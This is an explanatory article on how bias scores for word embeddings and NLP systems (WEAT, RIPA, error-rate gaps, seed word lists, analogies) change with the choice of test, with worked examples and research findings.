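# How bias scores in natural language processing depend on the choice of test

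## Intrinsic and extrinsic bias scores and how they are calculated

Natural language processing (NLP) is the part of computer science that deals with human language, including translation, search, speech recognition and chat assistants. Most NLP systems learn from large collections of text, and they pick up the stereotypes in that text along with grammar and facts. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have tried to measure this problem with bias scores. A bias score is a number meant to express how differently a model or system represents or treats social groups, such as women and men. To calculate one, a researcher has to choose the words that stand for each group, the sentences or prompts to put them in, a dataset and a formula. Together these choices make up the probe. Different probes often give different scores for the same model.

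An intrinsic bias score uses only a model's internal vectors or word probabilities. An extrinsic score uses the outputs of a system doing a task, such as sorting job applications, and is usually the difference in error rates between groups. Papers disagree on how to classify scores based on word probabilities. *MABEL* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2022) counts them as intrinsic, while *Choose Your Lenses* (Orgad and Belinkov, 2022) counts them as extrinsic because they are based on what the model predicts.

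### Words as vectors

A word embedding is a list of numbers, called a vector, that represents a word. An algorithm learns the numbers from the contexts in which the word occurs, so words that occur in similar contexts have similar vectors. The vectors for "nurse" and "doctor" are close together, for example, because both words occur near "hospital" and "patient". Embeddings often have around 300 numbers per word.

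The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of the vectors' matching entries, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Older algorithms such as word2vec, GloVe and fastText give each word one fixed vector, called a static embedding, so "bank" has the same vector in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans. Contextual models such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, use the surrounding sentence to compute a new vector each time a word occurs. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) found that in three contextual models, BERT, ELMo and GPT-2, a single static vector could explain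 on average less than 5% of the variance in a word's contextual vectors.

To measure bias in a static embedding, a researcher needs only lists of words. With a contextual model, the researcher must also choose sentences that contain those words.

### The Word Embedding Association Test

The best-known intrinsic metric is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017). They modelled it on the Implicit Association Test from psychology, in which people sort words into paired categories as fast as they can. Psychologists interpret faster responses as evidence of stronger mental associations. WEAT uses cosine similarity instead of reaction time.

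It needs four lists of seed words, the hand-chosen words that stand for a group or an idea. Two lists of equal length, X and Y, hold the target words, for instance technical occupations and caring ones. The other two, A and B, hold the attribute words, for instance male terms and female terms. The calculation begins with the association of one word w:

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B

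A positive value means that w lies closer to the A words on average. The test statistic adds up these associations for each target list and takes the difference:

s(X, Y, A, B) = sum of s(x, A, B) over all x in X − sum of s(y, A, B) over all y in Y

Papers that use WEAT as a bias metric usually report the effect size, which replaces the sums by means and divides by the spread of the associations:

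d = [mean of s(x, A, B) over X − mean of s(y, A, B) over Y] / standard deviation of s(w, A, B) over all target words

In an example with invented two-dimensional vectors, A contains only "he", at (1, 0), and B contains only "she", at (0, 1). The list X contains "engineer" and "programmer", and Y contains "nurse" and "librarian".

| Target word | Vector | Cosine with "he" | Cosine with "she" | Association s |
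|---|---|---|---|---|
| engineer (X) | (24, 7) | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| programmer (X) | (4, 3) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| nurse (Y) | (3, 4) | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| librarian (Y) | (1, 1) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.00 |

The test statistic is 0.88 − (−0.20) = 1.08. The mean association is 0.44 for X and −0.10 for Y, a difference of 0.54. The standard deviation of the four associations is about 0.33, so the effect size is about 1.65. This effect size is high, since the largest possible value is 2, as Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) noted in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, a draft of the same work.

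The effect size also depends on how the standard deviation is calculated. The figure of 0.33 comes from dividing the sum of the squared deviations by the number of words. Many software packages divide by the number of words minus one, which lowers the effect size to 1.43. With eight words in each target list, the two versions differ by only about 3%, but the difference can confuse a reader who tries to reproduce a published score.

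WEAT also has a p-value. To calculate it, the researcher pools the target words, splits them into two equal halves in every possible way, recomputes the test statistic for each split and counts how often it exceeds the original. Two lists of two words allow only six splits, far too few for an informative p-value, while two lists of eight allow 12,870.

Caliskan and colleagues ran ten such tests on a GloVe embedding trained on 840 billion words of web text. All ten results were in the direction expected from the psychological studies, with effect sizes from 1.06 to 1.81. Flowers lay closer to pleasant words than insects did (1.50), and male names lay closer to career words and female names to family words (1.81). They warn against comparing these figures with effect sizes from human studies, because the "subjects" are words rather than people.

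### Gaps in error rates

Extrinsic metrics start from the mistakes a system makes. Take a system that answers yes or no, and compare its answers with the correct ones, which researchers call gold labels. Three rates matter most:

- The true positive rate, also called recall, is the share of real positives to which the system answers yes.
- The false positive rate is the share of real negatives to which it wrongly answers yes.
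- Precision is the share of its yes answers that are correct.

A researcher calculates one of these rates for each group and subtracts one result from the other. Orgad and Belinkov give the example of software that filters job applications. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 100 qualified and 100 unqualified people of each gender apply.

| | Men | Women | Gap (men − women) |
|---|---|---|---|
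| Qualified applicants whom the filter accepts | 80 | 60 | |
| Unqualified applicants whom the filter accepts | 20 | 10 | |
| True positive rate | 0.80 | 0.60 | +0.20 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.10 | +0.10 |
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.86 | −0.06 |

The filter treats women worse by true positive rate, because it rejects a larger share of qualified women than of qualified men. But its precision is higher for women, since a woman it accepts is a little more likely to be qualified than a man it accepts. Which gap matters more depends on whom each kind of error harms, and for a qualified woman looking for work it is the gap in true positive rates.

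The order of subtraction can also mislead readers, because it differs between papers. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) subtract the disadvantaged group's rate from the privileged group's, so a positive gap signals unfairness to the disadvantaged group. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) plot the rate for women minus the rate for men. A gap of +0.20 in one paper corresponds to −0.20 in the other.

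### Tasks that recur in bias research

Coreference resolution is the task of identifying which words in a text refer to the same person or thing. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2018) introduced a test set for this task called WinoBias, with 3,160 sentences about people in 40 occupations. In "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", the system has to link "he" to the physician. This sentence is pro-stereotypical because most physicians are men in the US labour statistics used for the test set. Changing "he" to "she" makes it anti-stereotypical without changing the correct answer. The bias score is the difference in performance between pro-stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences. Type 1 sentences require knowledge of the world to resolve, while Type 2 sentences also contain grammatical clues.

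Hate speech detection classifies posts as hateful or harmless. Precision and recall both matter, because false positives can get harmless posts censored and false negatives leave abuse up. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues hand-labelled ten thousand test tweets as targeting men, women or neither, and compared a detector's performance on the first two groups.

In occupation prediction, a classifier reads a short biography and predicts the person's job. For their Bias in Bios dataset, De-Arteaga and colleagues collected 397,340 online biographies covering 28 occupations and removed the opening sentence, which states the job. The classifier has to infer "nurse", for instance, from a mention of patient support and years of experience in weight loss surgery. The researchers infer each person's likely gender from the pronouns in the text. For each occupation, they calculate the gap between the true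 positive rates for women and men, which gives 28 gaps per classifier. Reporting a single bias score requires choosing how to combine these gaps.

### What a correlation between two metrics would show

Running WEAT takes far less work than building and testing a coreference system. If the two gave matching results, researchers could use WEAT instead of the coreference test. To check whether they match, researchers score many versions of a model, some more biased than others, with both metrics and calculate the correlation coefficient between the scores.

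Pearson's coefficient, r, measures how closely the pairs of scores fit a straight line:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the two scores of model i, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all models. The coefficient runs from −1 to 1. Some papers report its square, which removes the sign. Spearman's coefficient applies the same formula to ranks, so it measures only how similarly the two metrics rank the models. If four models have WEAT effect sizes of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.8 and error gaps of 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, Spearman's coefficient is 1 because the order is identical. Pearson's is 0.90 because the last model lies off the line through the other three.

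Pearson and Spearman coefficients are often close in practice. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues measured how strongly occupation words were associated with female terms in GloVe and word2vec, and found a Pearson coefficient of 0.88 and a Spearman coefficient of 0.86 between the two embeddings. Because this result compares one metric on two embeddings, it does not show whether WEAT agrees with anything outside the embedding.

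A high positive correlation between an intrinsic and an extrinsic metric would mean that models with lower intrinsic scores also tend to treat groups more equally in use. A correlation near zero would mean that the intrinsic score does not predict how equally a model treats groups in use. A negative correlation would be worse, because a developer who chose the model with the lowest intrinsic score would tend to pick one with a larger gap between groups.

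A weak correlation is harder to interpret than a strong one. Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, point out that the two metrics may concern different stereotypes. One of the standard WEAT word lists links gender to mathematics and the arts, whereas WinoBias links gender to jobs. If WEAT and WinoBias scores do not correlate, the reason could be this mismatch or a deeper difference between the metrics, and one cannot tell which from the correlation coefficient alone.

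A correlation can also serve as a bias score. De-Arteaga and colleagues correlated each classifier's 28 gaps with the share of women in each occupation and found coefficients between 0.71 and 0.86. Their classifiers were relatively better at recognising women in occupations where most workers are women.

### Changes in size, sign and ranking

Changing the probe can alter a result in several ways, the mildest of which is a change in the size of the score. Caliskan and colleagues compared European American and African American names using two published lists of pleasant and unpleasant words. The longer list gave an effect size of 1.50 and the shorter one 1.28, and both support the same conclusion. *From co-creation to technical bias detection methods*, a report from a project on bias in hiring technology, found a larger shift when applying WEAT to Icelandic embeddings. One version of the test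 linking gender to mathematics and the arts gave 0.02, effectively no bias, and another gave 0.90, which was statistically significant.

The sign of the effect size gives the direction of the bias, and changing a single word can reverse it. With the invented vectors above, replacing "engineer", one of the four target words, with "designer", at (7, 24), changes the effect size from 1.65 to −0.43, even though the embedding stays the same. In the Icelandic results, two versions of a test linking national origin to success gave −0.13 and 1.04. This real example is weaker because −0.13 was too small to distinguish from zero, so the two results differ more in whether they show a bias than in its direction.

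Third, the ranking of models may change, which matters most to anyone choosing between them. Zhao and colleagues compared a neural coreference system with an older one based on hand-designed features, using the development half of WinoBias. They measured both by F1, which combines precision and recall into one score out of 100.

| Gap between pro- and anti-stereotypical sentences, in F1 points | Type 1 | Type 2 |
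|---|---|---|
| Neural system | 26.6 | 13.5 |
| Feature-based system | 10.6 | 15.7 |

The neural system looks much more biased than the other system on Type 1 sentences and slightly less biased on Type 2. On the test half of the data, however, the neural system also had the larger Type 2 gap, at 11.3 points compared with 10.7. The ranking of two systems with similar bias scores can therefore change between two samples of the same kind of sentence.

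The sizes of two bias scores are comparable only if the same formula produced them. A WEAT effect size of 1.5 and a recall gap of 0.2 have no common unit, so we can't say which shows more bias. Across metrics, a reader can compare signs and rankings, or calculate the correlation between scores over many models.

### Why researchers came to rely on intrinsic scores

Intrinsic metrics are popular largely because they are convenient. WEAT needs an embedding and some word lists, and the lists already exist. An extrinsic metric needs a trained system and test data that record both the correct answer and each person's group, and Orgad and Belinkov found few datasets with the necessary gold labels. He et al. likewise attribute the popularity of intrinsic metrics to their needing little time and few resources. They were widely used by the early 2020s. Goldfarb-Tarrant et al. counted 34 conference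 papers since January 2020 that used WEAT or its adaptation to whole sentences. Orgad and Belinkov reviewed 36 papers, mostly on debiasing (changing training data, vectors or a model to lower a bias score), and found that a third reported only intrinsic scores.

Caliskan and colleagues built WEAT to show that text carries human associations, so they were studying the embedding itself. Later researchers used it to judge whether a model was safe to build on, which assumes that a lower score in the embedding leads to fairer treatment in the application. This is plausible because a system that starts from less stereotyped vectors has less stereotype to pass on. But the system also learns from the training data for its task, which can bring the stereotype back. It is also unclear who is harmed, or how, when male names lie closer to career words than female names do.

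Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues wrote that they knew of no earlier research confirming the assumption, and their own experiments mostly failed to support it. They still consider WEAT a good descriptive tool for computational social science. According to *ML-EAT* (2024), it remains among the most widely adopted measures of bias in that field. For language models, *How far can bias go?* (2024) describes a shift towards extrinsic methods, whose results depend on how researchers write the test sentences.

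## Changing the word lists in tests of word embeddings

The effect of a word list on a bias score is easiest to see in static embeddings, because a researcher can swap one seed word for another and recompute the score in seconds. In *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020) scored the names of 320 professions with ten base pairs, which are pairs of seed words that define a gender direction. They used the word2vec embedding for Google News, which has 300 numbers per word. Three of the base pairs are pronouns: (she, he), (her, his) and (herself, himself). Two are family terms, (mother, father) and (daughter, son), and one consists of first names, (Mary, John). The other four are (woman, man), (girl, boy), (gal, guy) and (female, male).

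Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, had already used the same ten pairs and checked them against human judgement. They asked American crowd workers for words that are female or male by definition, such as "waitress", and for words with a gender stereotype, such as "sewing". For each word, they then checked which member of each base pair was closer. The pair (she, he) gave the right gender for 92% of the definitional words and 89% of the stereotyped ones. The lowest score was 75% for both kinds of word, from (Mary, John) on definitional words and (female, male) on stereotyped ones. None of the ten pairs is an obviously bad choice, so a good measure should give similar results with all of them.

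### Four measures, three formulas

Each measure that Zhang and colleagues compared scores a single word w against a base pair (x, y). If the female word comes first in the pair, a positive score means that w leans female and a negative score means that it leans male.

Direct bias comes from Bolukbasi and colleagues. With one base pair, and with all vectors scaled to length 1, it is

DB(w) = w · (x − y)

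In their own paper, Bolukbasi and colleagues also scored a whole embedding. They combined the ten pairs into one gender direction g and averaged |cos(w, g)|ᶜ over words that should be neutral, where a lower c makes the measure stricter. For 327 occupations and c = 1, the result was 0.08. This score ignores the sign of the cosine, so it measures how gendered the occupation words are on average but not whether each one is closer to male or female words.

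WEAT is built from the word association score, s(w, A, B). When A and B each hold a single word, x and y, this score becomes cos(w, x) − cos(w, y). It then equals direct bias, because the dot product of two vectors of length 1 is their cosine. The four measures therefore give only three different scores.

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, proposed the relational inner product association, or RIPA. It leaves the word vectors at their original lengths and divides by the length of the difference between the two base words:

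RIPA(w) = w · (x − y) / ‖x − y‖

The neighbourhood bias metric goes back to Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*. They noticed that after debiasing, "nurse" may no longer lie closer to explicitly female words but still lies close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Their measure therefore looks at a word's neighbours. Zhang and colleagues write it as

NBM(w) = (female-leaning neighbours − male-leaning neighbours) / 100

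This score uses the 100 nearest neighbours of w in a list of 26,145 gender-neutral words. Direct bias determines which way each neighbour leans, so the base pair affects this score too.

A small example shows how a change of base pair can reverse a sign. Take a word with the vector (0.3, −0.4) and two possible gender directions, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), both of length 1:

0.3 × 1 + (−0.4) × 0 = +0.3

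0.3 × 0.6 + (−0.4) × 0.8 = 0.18 − 0.32 = −0.14

The word leans female by the first direction and male by the second, although the two directions are fairly similar, with a cosine of 0.6. In the Google News embedding, the directions of the ten base pairs have an average cosine of 0.5 with each other. That is high compared with directions between randomly chosen words, which have an average cosine of 0.00, but low enough that a word can still lean female by one pair and male by another.

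### Agreement between ten base pairs

To measure how often the base pairs agree, Zhang and colleagues treated each pair as a rater who labels every profession "female" or "male". They then calculated Fleiss' kappa, a statistic for agreement among several raters that corrects for chance:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the share of rater pairs that agree, averaged over all professions, and Pₑ is the share expected by chance. Each base pair counts as one rater, so ten base pairs form 45 rater pairs. If seven base pairs label a profession male and three label it female, 21 rater pairs agree on "male" and 3 on "female", which gives an agreement of 24/45, or 0.53. This is barely above the agreement expected by chance if half of all labels are male, which is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. Kappa is 1 when all raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance.

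| Measure | Kappa for direction | Base pair changes with a large change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Direct bias / word association | 0.45 | 69% |
| RIPA | 0.42 | 66% |
| Neighbourhood bias metric | 0.29 | 71% |

By the usual convention, the first two kappas count as moderate agreement and the third as fair. If male and female labels were equally common, a kappa of 0.45 would mean that two base pairs agree on about 73% of professions, and a kappa of 0.29 that they agree on about 65%, compared with 50% by chance. For direct bias and RIPA, only about a quarter of the professions had the same direction of bias with all ten pairs, and for the neighbourhood metric, fewer than 15% did. For example, RIPA scores "surgeon" as male with (she, he) and female with (woman, man).

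These scores have no natural unit, so "large" in the last column of the table needs a definition. Zhang and colleagues scored 48,088 common words with all ten base pairs and counted a change of at least one standard deviation of those scores as relevant. The scores roughly follow a normal distribution, so a change of that size can move an average word into the most female sixth of the vocabulary.

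Some of the reversals surely mean little, because both scores are close to zero and a tiny change is enough to flip the sign. But about two-thirds of the changes in base pair also shifted the score by a full standard deviation, so near-zero scores can't be the whole explanation. Other meanings of the base words probably contribute. Bolukbasi and colleagues preferred (she, he) to (woman, man) partly because "man" can also mean humankind, and they mention "oh man!" and "man the station" as other uses. "Gal" and "guy" are more casual than the words in the other pairs.

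The choice between direct bias and RIPA matters less than the choice of base pair. When Zhang and colleagues kept the base pair fixed, these two measures agreed on direction with an average kappa of 0.83. They agreed this well because their formulas are similar and can give opposite signs only if the vectors of the two base words differ in length. The neighbourhood metric agreed less well with direct bias (0.48) and RIPA (0.49).

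### Plurals, capital letters and animals

Capitalising the words in a base pair also changes the results. Zhang and colleagues capitalised all ten pairs, replacing (she, he) with (She, He), for example, and compared the directions for the 320 professions. The average kappa was between 0.39 and 0.43, depending on the measure. (She, He) had one of the higher kappas, at 0.80 for RIPA. (Gal, Guy) had the lowest, at 0.03 for direct bias and 0.04 for RIPA, perhaps because both words are also first names when capitalised.

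They also changed the form of the profession words. For 230 of them, the embedding has separate vectors for the plural, capitalised and all-capitals forms, such as "professors", "Professor" and "PROFESSOR". The table gives the average agreement with the ordinary form.

| Measure | Plural | Capitalised | All capitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct bias / word association | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| RIPA | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.32 |
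| Neighbourhood bias metric | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.40 |

When direct bias is measured with the base pair (she, he), "surgeon" scores as male and "surgeons" as female. The neighbourhood metric, which did worst when the base pair changed, does best with changes in word form because different forms of a word tend to share the neighbours it depends on.

Singular and plural forms occur in different contexts, so "surgeons" could have different associations from "surgeon" in the news text used to train the embedding. The score would then describe the vector correctly but still be a poor guide to a social stereotype, since hardly anyone thinks of one surgeon as male and several surgeons as female.

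Most words have no correct bias score to compare with, but Zhang and colleagues found two groups of words that have an expected gender. The first was 13 pairs of animal names such as (hen, rooster). Agreement (kappa) between the expected and measured gender was 0.42 for direct bias, 0.35 for RIPA and 0.15 for the neighbourhood metric, which labelled "bull" female when it used the pair (woman, man). The second group was 58 words based on the Bem Sex Role Inventory, a 1974 list of traits considered socially desirable for women or for men. Average kappas for these words were between 0.17 and 0.19. With (woman, man), the neighbourhood metric labelled "compassionate" male and "compassionately" female.

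The results for traits may be poor because the measures miss stereotypes that are in the embedding, or because the Google News text does not contain the stereotypes of 1974. The results for animal names are less ambiguous, although some of the names, such as "lion", can refer to either sex. The trait results also depended heavily on the base pair. The pair (mother, father) reached a kappa of 0.45 or 0.46 with every measure, while (woman, man) was close to zero.

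### Steering WEAT, and the case for RIPA

Ethayarajh and colleagues argued that the choice of word lists can distort WEAT, even though using whole lists ought to make the test less sensitive to any one word. They gave two mathematical reasons.

WEAT scores can depend on how frequent the attribute words are. In embeddings such as word2vec and GloVe, more frequent words tend to have longer vectors. Ethayarajh and colleagues call a word unbiased if its dot products with the two attribute words are equal. Suppose a word's vector has length 1 and a dot product of 2 with both "x" and "y". If the vector for "x" has length 4 and the vector for "y", a more frequent word, has length 5, the cosines are 0.5 and 0.4. WEAT compares cosines, so it gives this unbiased word an association of 0.1. The problem is usually small with "man" and "woman" because they are about equally frequent, but it could be larger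 for lists such as pleasant and unpleasant words. The proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues assumes that the embedding perfectly reproduces the statistics of its training text, which real embeddings only approximate. Later work also raised concerns about word frequency, including *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (2023), which used English Wikipedia.

The other reason applies when each list holds one word. Call the associations of the two target words a and b. Both lie half of |a − b| away from their mean, so the standard deviation is |a − b| / 2. The effect size is

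(a − b) / (|a − b| / 2)

which is always 2 or −2, the largest values possible, however small the difference between a and b. To show the consequences, Ethayarajh and colleagues compared "door" with "curtain".

| Attribute words | Test statistic | Effect size | p-value | Result for "door" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| masculine, feminine | 0.021 | 2.0 | 0.0 | more male |
| girlish, boyish | −0.042 | −2.0 | 0.5 | inconclusive |
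| woman, man | 0.071 | 2.0 | 0.0 | more female |

The p-values are meaningless here, even though they look impressive. With one target word on each side, there are only two ways to split them, the original and the one with the two words swapped, so p can only be 0 or 0.5. If the original statistic is positive, the swapped one is negative and p is 0. If the original is negative, the swapped one is larger and p is 0.5.

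Caliskan and colleagues never ran WEAT on single words, and with eight words per list the effect size can take other values. So the door example shows how badly the test performs in an extreme case, but doesn't by itself discredit the published results. The frequency problem, however, can affect lists of any length.

RIPA was meant to solve both problems. It doesn't divide by the length of each attribute word, and its score has a clear meaning for word2vec. Under the assumptions of the proof, the score is proportional to log[p(w|x) / p(w|y)], where p(w|x) is the probability of finding w near x in the training text. Researchers can therefore compare the bias in an embedding with the bias in the text it came from. Ethayarajh and colleagues did this for Wikipedia, averaging over ten base pairs. For 200 neutral words, the average strength of the gender association was nearly the same in the text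 (0.125) and in the embedding (0.119). For 68 stereotyped words, it rose from 0.253 in the text to 0.450 in the embedding. The female association of "nurse" rose from 0.190 to 1.047.

They also argued that RIPA hardly depends on the base pair. Two pairs with roughly the same difference vector give roughly the same score, so they expected replacing (man, woman) with (king, queen) to have a negligible effect. When Zhang and colleagues made this replacement, the direction of bias changed for 91 of the 320 professions (28%). The algebra is correct, but the difference vectors in the Google News embedding are not similar enough for it to apply. Bolukbasi and colleagues had already pointed out in 2016 that the differences between gendered word pairs are not parallel in practice.

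Averaging scores over many word pairs avoids relying on any one pair, but it hides how much the scores differ between pairs. *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (2023) instead gives the minimum, median and maximum RIPA score over all pairs of feminine and masculine words in the WEAT lists, which shows whether the direction of a word's bias depends on the pair.

### Where seed words come from

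Researchers often copy their seed words from one another. Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, collected 178 lists of seed words from 18 highly cited papers on bias measurement and tried to trace their origins. Many papers combined several sources. Seven reused lists from earlier bias research, seven used words extracted from the texts under study, six borrowed from the social sciences and five used words chosen by hand. Three adapted dictionaries or similar resources, two used words from crowd workers and two used population data such as the US census.

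Some of the lists contain the bias they are supposed to measure. One list for domestic work includes "mom" and "mum", so it would link housework to women in any embedding. A list for ugliness includes "fat" and "wrinkled". The word "cancer" on a list of unpleasant words is less obviously a problem, but some texts may mention the disease more often in connection with certain groups.

Antoniak and Mimno imagined a scholar who wants to know whether book reviews portray women more negatively in some genres than in others. They trained word2vec embeddings on Goodreads reviews, 197,000 of romance novels and 136,000 of history books and biographies. Then they took six published lists of female words and measured how close each was to the average vector of a list of unpleasant words. The results were similar for all six lists in the romance reviews but varied widely in the history and biography reviews.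 With some lists, the genres did not differ significantly, while with others the difference was much larger, so the scholar's conclusion would depend on which list they used.

Most of the six lists contain words like "woman", "she" and "daughter", but one consists of stereotypically female roles such as "nanny", "librarians" and "socialite", so the lists are not equally good substitutes for one another. A different result with that list may reflect attitudes to those roles, which makes the example weaker evidence of random instability. But a reader who sees only the label "female words" still can't tell which kind of list produced a score.

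Antoniak and Mimno also looked for a way to detect unsuitable lists before using them. Their coherence score starts from the direction between the average vectors of two lists. They rank the whole vocabulary along this direction, calculate the average rank of each list and take the difference, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A high score means that the direction separates the two lists well. These are some of the scores for published lists in an embedding of Wikipedia articles:

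| First list | Second list | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Career: executive, management, … | Family: home, parents, … | 0.933 |
| Female: sister, mother, aunt, … | Male: brother, father, uncle, … | 0.909 |
| Female: countrywoman, sororal, witches, … | Male: countryman, fraternal, wizards, … | 0.375 |
| Black surnames: Harris, Robinson, Howard, … | White surnames: Harris, Nelson, Robinson, … | 0.050 |

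The two lists of surnames overlap, so a test based on them can measure almost nothing. But high coherence doesn't guarantee a good test. The direction between "mom" and "executive" would probably separate its lists well too, even if it didn't capture the concept the researcher had in mind.

The order of the words can also matter. Bolukbasi and colleagues' method for finding a gender direction takes the differences between paired words and extracts their first principal component, the direction that accounts for the most variation among them. In an embedding of *New York Times* articles, Antoniak and Mimno found one dominant component for the usual gender pairs. When they shuffled the pairs, so that "woman" might be matched with "his", the dominance disappeared, as it should if the component reflected gender. But with pairs for social class, such as (richest, poorest), the first component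 explained more of the variation after shuffling than before. A dominant component is therefore weak evidence that the pairs define the intended concept.

Van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022) repeated the study in *[Re] Badder Seeds*. The original code was not public, so they rewrote it from the paper's description and from emails with Antoniak. They again found that lists with the same label gave very different scores, that shuffling could spoil the gender direction, and that similar lists had low coherence. They could not match the vocabulary sizes. For the Wikipedia articles, they counted 228,318 different words, compared with 546,828 in the original.

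Antoniak and Mimno generated artificial seed lists and found that the more similar two lists were, the less variation their first principal component explained, with a Pearson correlation of −0.67 in the Wikipedia embedding. Van der Togt and colleagues found the same negative relationship for Wikipedia and the *New York Times*, but in the two sets of Goodreads reviews it was almost absent or slightly positive. A check that works on one collection of texts may therefore fail on another, although the link between similarity and coherence appeared in all four sets.

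Even carefully chosen lists can be too short. *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) reanalysed common bias tests with a statistical model that accounts for uncertainty at the level of individual words. With the short lists typical of these tests, there was usually no strong reason to claim a systematic bias, and most differences were small. Differences were noticeable at the level of single words only for the gender-related words. The results also varied greatly between words representing the same group.

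### Scores that stay stable

Some changes to the test leave the score reliable. Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, used measurement theory to separate kinds of stability. A measurement is reliable to the extent that it gives the same result when features that should not matter change. Here, these features include the random numbers at the start of training, the formula, the base pair and the words chosen for a concept.

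Du and colleagues trained embeddings with word2vec and GloVe on Wikipedia articles and on two Reddit forums, one about science and one about history. For each combination of algorithm and text, they trained 32 versions that differed only in their random seed. They used 23 base pairs and the same three formulas as Zhang and colleagues.

Retraining the embedding changed the bias scores little. Du and colleagues measured this test-retest reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when repeated measurements are identical. Most words and base pairs scored above 0.6, whichever formula they used. Rare words were less reliable. In the word2vec embeddings of Wikipedia, 0.1% of the full vocabulary scored below 0.5, ten times the share among the 10,000 most common words in another large collection of text. Singular base pairs such as (boy, girl) were more stable than plural ones such as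 (boys, girls).

The formulas agreed much less well. Most words and base pairs had low intraclass correlations between direct bias, RIPA and the neighbourhood metric, and the training algorithm alone explained 43% of the variation in agreement from word to word. Yet Pearson correlations between the formulas were high, from 0.836 to 0.923 for word scores. An intraclass correlation also falls when the formulas' scores differ in spread, so formulas with a low one may still put words in much the same order.

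The third kind of reliability is internal consistency, or how well the parts of a test agree with one another. It is usually measured by Cronbach's alpha, and researchers generally consider a value of at least 0.7 acceptable. Most of the word lists for concepts reached that level, as did the 23 base pairs taken together. The words for mathematics were consistent in the science forum but not in the history forum, so a list's consistency can depend on the text.

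Acceptable consistency across base pairs seems to contradict the reversals that Zhang and colleagues found, but alpha measures something different. It rises with the number of items in a test. If k items have an average correlation of r with one another, and their scores vary equally, then

α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With 23 base pairs, an average correlation of only 0.1 gives an alpha of 2.3 / 3.2 = 0.72. An alpha above 0.7 therefore supports using the average over all 23 pairs, but not relying on (she, he) alone, because any two pairs can still often disagree.

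Du and colleagues did not test validity, which is how well a measurement captures what it is meant to measure. A score could be the same in every retrained embedding and for every word list and still have little to do with stereotypes.

### "Man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker"

The best-known evidence of bias in word embeddings is not a bias score at all. It is an analogy, which Bolukbasi and colleagues put in the title of their paper. Analogies had become popular because simple arithmetic on word vectors seemed to capture meaning: starting from "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" leads close to "queen". To complete "a is to b as c is to ?", a program looks for the word d with the highest value of

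cos(d, b − a + c)

For a = "man", b = "computer programmer" and c = "woman", the answer in the Google News embedding was "homemaker".

Bolukbasi and colleagues also designed a method that needs only two input words, such as "she" and "he". It searches for pairs of words whose difference points in nearly the same direction as that between "she" and "he". The two words must be within a distance of 1 of each other, so that their meanings are related. Among the top 150 pairs, at least five of ten crowd workers judged 72 appropriate (such as queen–king) and 29 stereotyped (such as nurse–surgeon). Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) pointed out in *Fair is Better than Sensational* that the famous "computer programmer" analogy came from the older method, which takes three input words. The newer method could not have produced it, because "computer programmer" was too rare to be among the 50,000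 words that Bolukbasi and colleagues searched.

The older method does not allow the program to return any of its input words, a rule that few readers outside the field knew about. Bolukbasi and colleagues mention the rule in an appendix and explain that without it, the closest answer is often the input word itself. The rule also makes "man is to doctor as woman is to doctor" impossible, however unbiased the embedding may be. Nissim and colleagues removed the rule and ran the best-known queries again.

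| Query | Answer with the rule | Answer without the rule |
|---|---|---|
| man : doctor, woman : ? | gynecologist | doctor |
| he : doctor, she : ? | nurse | doctor |
| man : computer programmer, woman : ? | homemaker | computer programmer |

The last column does not show that the embedding is fair. Without the rule, the method also fails on harmless analogies, often with answers like "man is to king as woman is to king". Its accuracy on a standard set of analogies dropped from 74% to 21%. "Doctor" is therefore no better evidence of fairness than "nurse" is of bias. Nissim and colleagues stress that embeddings do contain human biases and argue only that analogies are a poor way to find them.

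The newer method's answers also depend on its settings. For "man is to doctor as woman is to ?", Nissim and colleagues got "midwife" with the original settings. Limiting the vocabulary to the 25,000 most frequent words gave "nurse", and expanding it to 100,000 gave "gynecologist", which ranks 51,839th and had just missed the original cutoff. Lowering the maximum distance from 1 to 0.8 gave "doctors".

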